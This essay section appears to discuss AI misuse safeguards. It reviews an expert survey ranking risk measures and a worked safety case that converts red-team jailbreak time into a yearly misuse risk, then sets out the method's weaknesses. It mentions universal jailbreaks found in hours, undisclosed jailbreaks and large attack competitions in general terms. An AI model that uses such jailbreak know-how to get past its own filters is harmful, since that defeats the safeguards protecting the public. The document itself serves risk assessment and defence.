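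| Measure | Experts who agreed it would reduce the risk (lowest to highest of the four) |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Risk-focused company governance | 59–79% |
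| Input and output filtering | 51–84% |
| Risk limits set by a third party | 51–78% |

Filtering is the only technical safeguard among the final eight. Data curation, unlearning, training against jailbreaks and capability restrictions were on the longer list but were not chosen.

This ranking doesn't show that audits prevent more harm than filters. An audit can't block a request for a weapon design, but it can reveal that the filter meant to block it doesn't work. The two measures depend on each other, so rating them separately is misleading. The percentages also measure only how many experts expect some reduction in risk, not how large a reduction they expect.

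Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that their survey assumed each measure would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. For filters and unlearning, the main doubt is whether they can be executed well. Only 7.9% of the sample worked in industry, where most of the unpublished evidence is. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible, including unlearning, which Łucki and colleagues showed that same year to be easily reversed. The survey appeared in November 2024, before the large red-team tests of filters. The survey is reasonable evidence that specialists want outside scrutiny of AI companies, but weak evidence about which technical safeguard works best.

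### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If a model lacks a dangerous ability, its developer can simply show that. If the model has the ability, the argument has to rest on the safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through such an argument for an imaginary company:

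1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need.
2. Red-team members try to get useful answers, and the company records how many requests each fulfils as the hours pass.
3. The company adds time for account bans, which a separate team tries to evade.
4. Specialists estimate how long novices would persist with an attack, and how likely they would be to succeed after a given time.
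5. The company combines these figures into a yearly risk, and keeps updating it after release as new jailbreaks appear.

The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a success, f(t) describes how much time people invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The company calculates R with the protected model and again with no model at all. The difference is the risk the model adds.

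Safeguards enter the formula by delaying success. Let Q be the number of harmful requests a novice makes per day with an unprotected model, so that r requests take r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) days, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose there are ten attempts a year and an unprotected model gives a novice a 20% chance of success after 30 days' work. If 40% of attempts last that long, the expected number of successes is 0.8 a year. If safeguards add 60 days and only 5% of attempts last 90 days, the expected number falls to 0.1. If 0.05 successes a year would have happened without any model, the model's contribution drops from 0.75 to 0.05.

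### Where the estimate is weakest

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model and list six assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". A conservative assumption overstates the risk.

The choice of whose time to measure matters most. UK AISI's experts needed just over seven hours to find a universal jailbreak for the better protected of two systems, and further requests would then have taken almost no extra effort. If the example used that figure, safeguards would add about one working day instead of 60, nearly as many people would persist, and the expected successes would stay close to 0.8. The protection therefore depends largely on how much longer a novice takes than an expert, which an expert red team can't measure. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to be more skilled than the attackers, so that any error overstates the risk, but they also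 warn that overly conservative estimates amount to "crying wolf".

The model treats attempts as independent, but one published jailbreak can help every attacker at once. To account for this, Clymer and colleagues simulate all safeguards suddenly failing. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to reach the limit, and the company allows itself one month to respond. If a group found a jailbreak and kept it secret, the company would not know to respond unless its own red team or monitoring found the same weakness.

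Timing is a bigger problem for cyberattacks. The model counts only attempts that last more than two weeks, which may suit a biological weapons project. An agent attacking a network by itself could do damage before anybody reads the logs. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to harms that happen quickly or need few requests. They also consider only novice attackers with less than $30,000, so a company would need a separate argument to cover experts and well-funded groups.

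The number of attempts and the damage from each are mostly guesses. The risk estimate is proportional to both, so a tenfold error in either makes it wrong by a factor of ten. The comparison between a protected and an unprotected model is more reliable because both numbers cancel out. In the example, safeguards cut successes eightfold whether there are ten attempts a year or a thousand. But a safety case has to show that the risk is below a fixed limit, so it still depends on both guesses.

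Ziosi and colleagues question whether safety cases suit AI. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and the method becomes less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. A safety case can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, so it may create a false sense of safety. Ziosi and colleagues also ask how much a failed red-team attack should count in a safeguard's favour, since red teams often miss failures that appear after release. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. Filters can also become less accurate as users and models change, which is a reason for a safety case to expire, as SAGE's release record does.

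Companies have begun to use parts of the method anyway. The Frontier Model Forum points to a report in which Anthropic explained why it considered the remaining risk from Claude 4 low, and what it had to keep doing to keep it low. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that more research is needed to relate red-team results to overall risk. Even a rough safety case shows outsiders which estimates a decision depends on. In Clymer and colleagues' example, measuring how long novices take to get past the safeguards would probably reduce uncertainty more than another test with experts.
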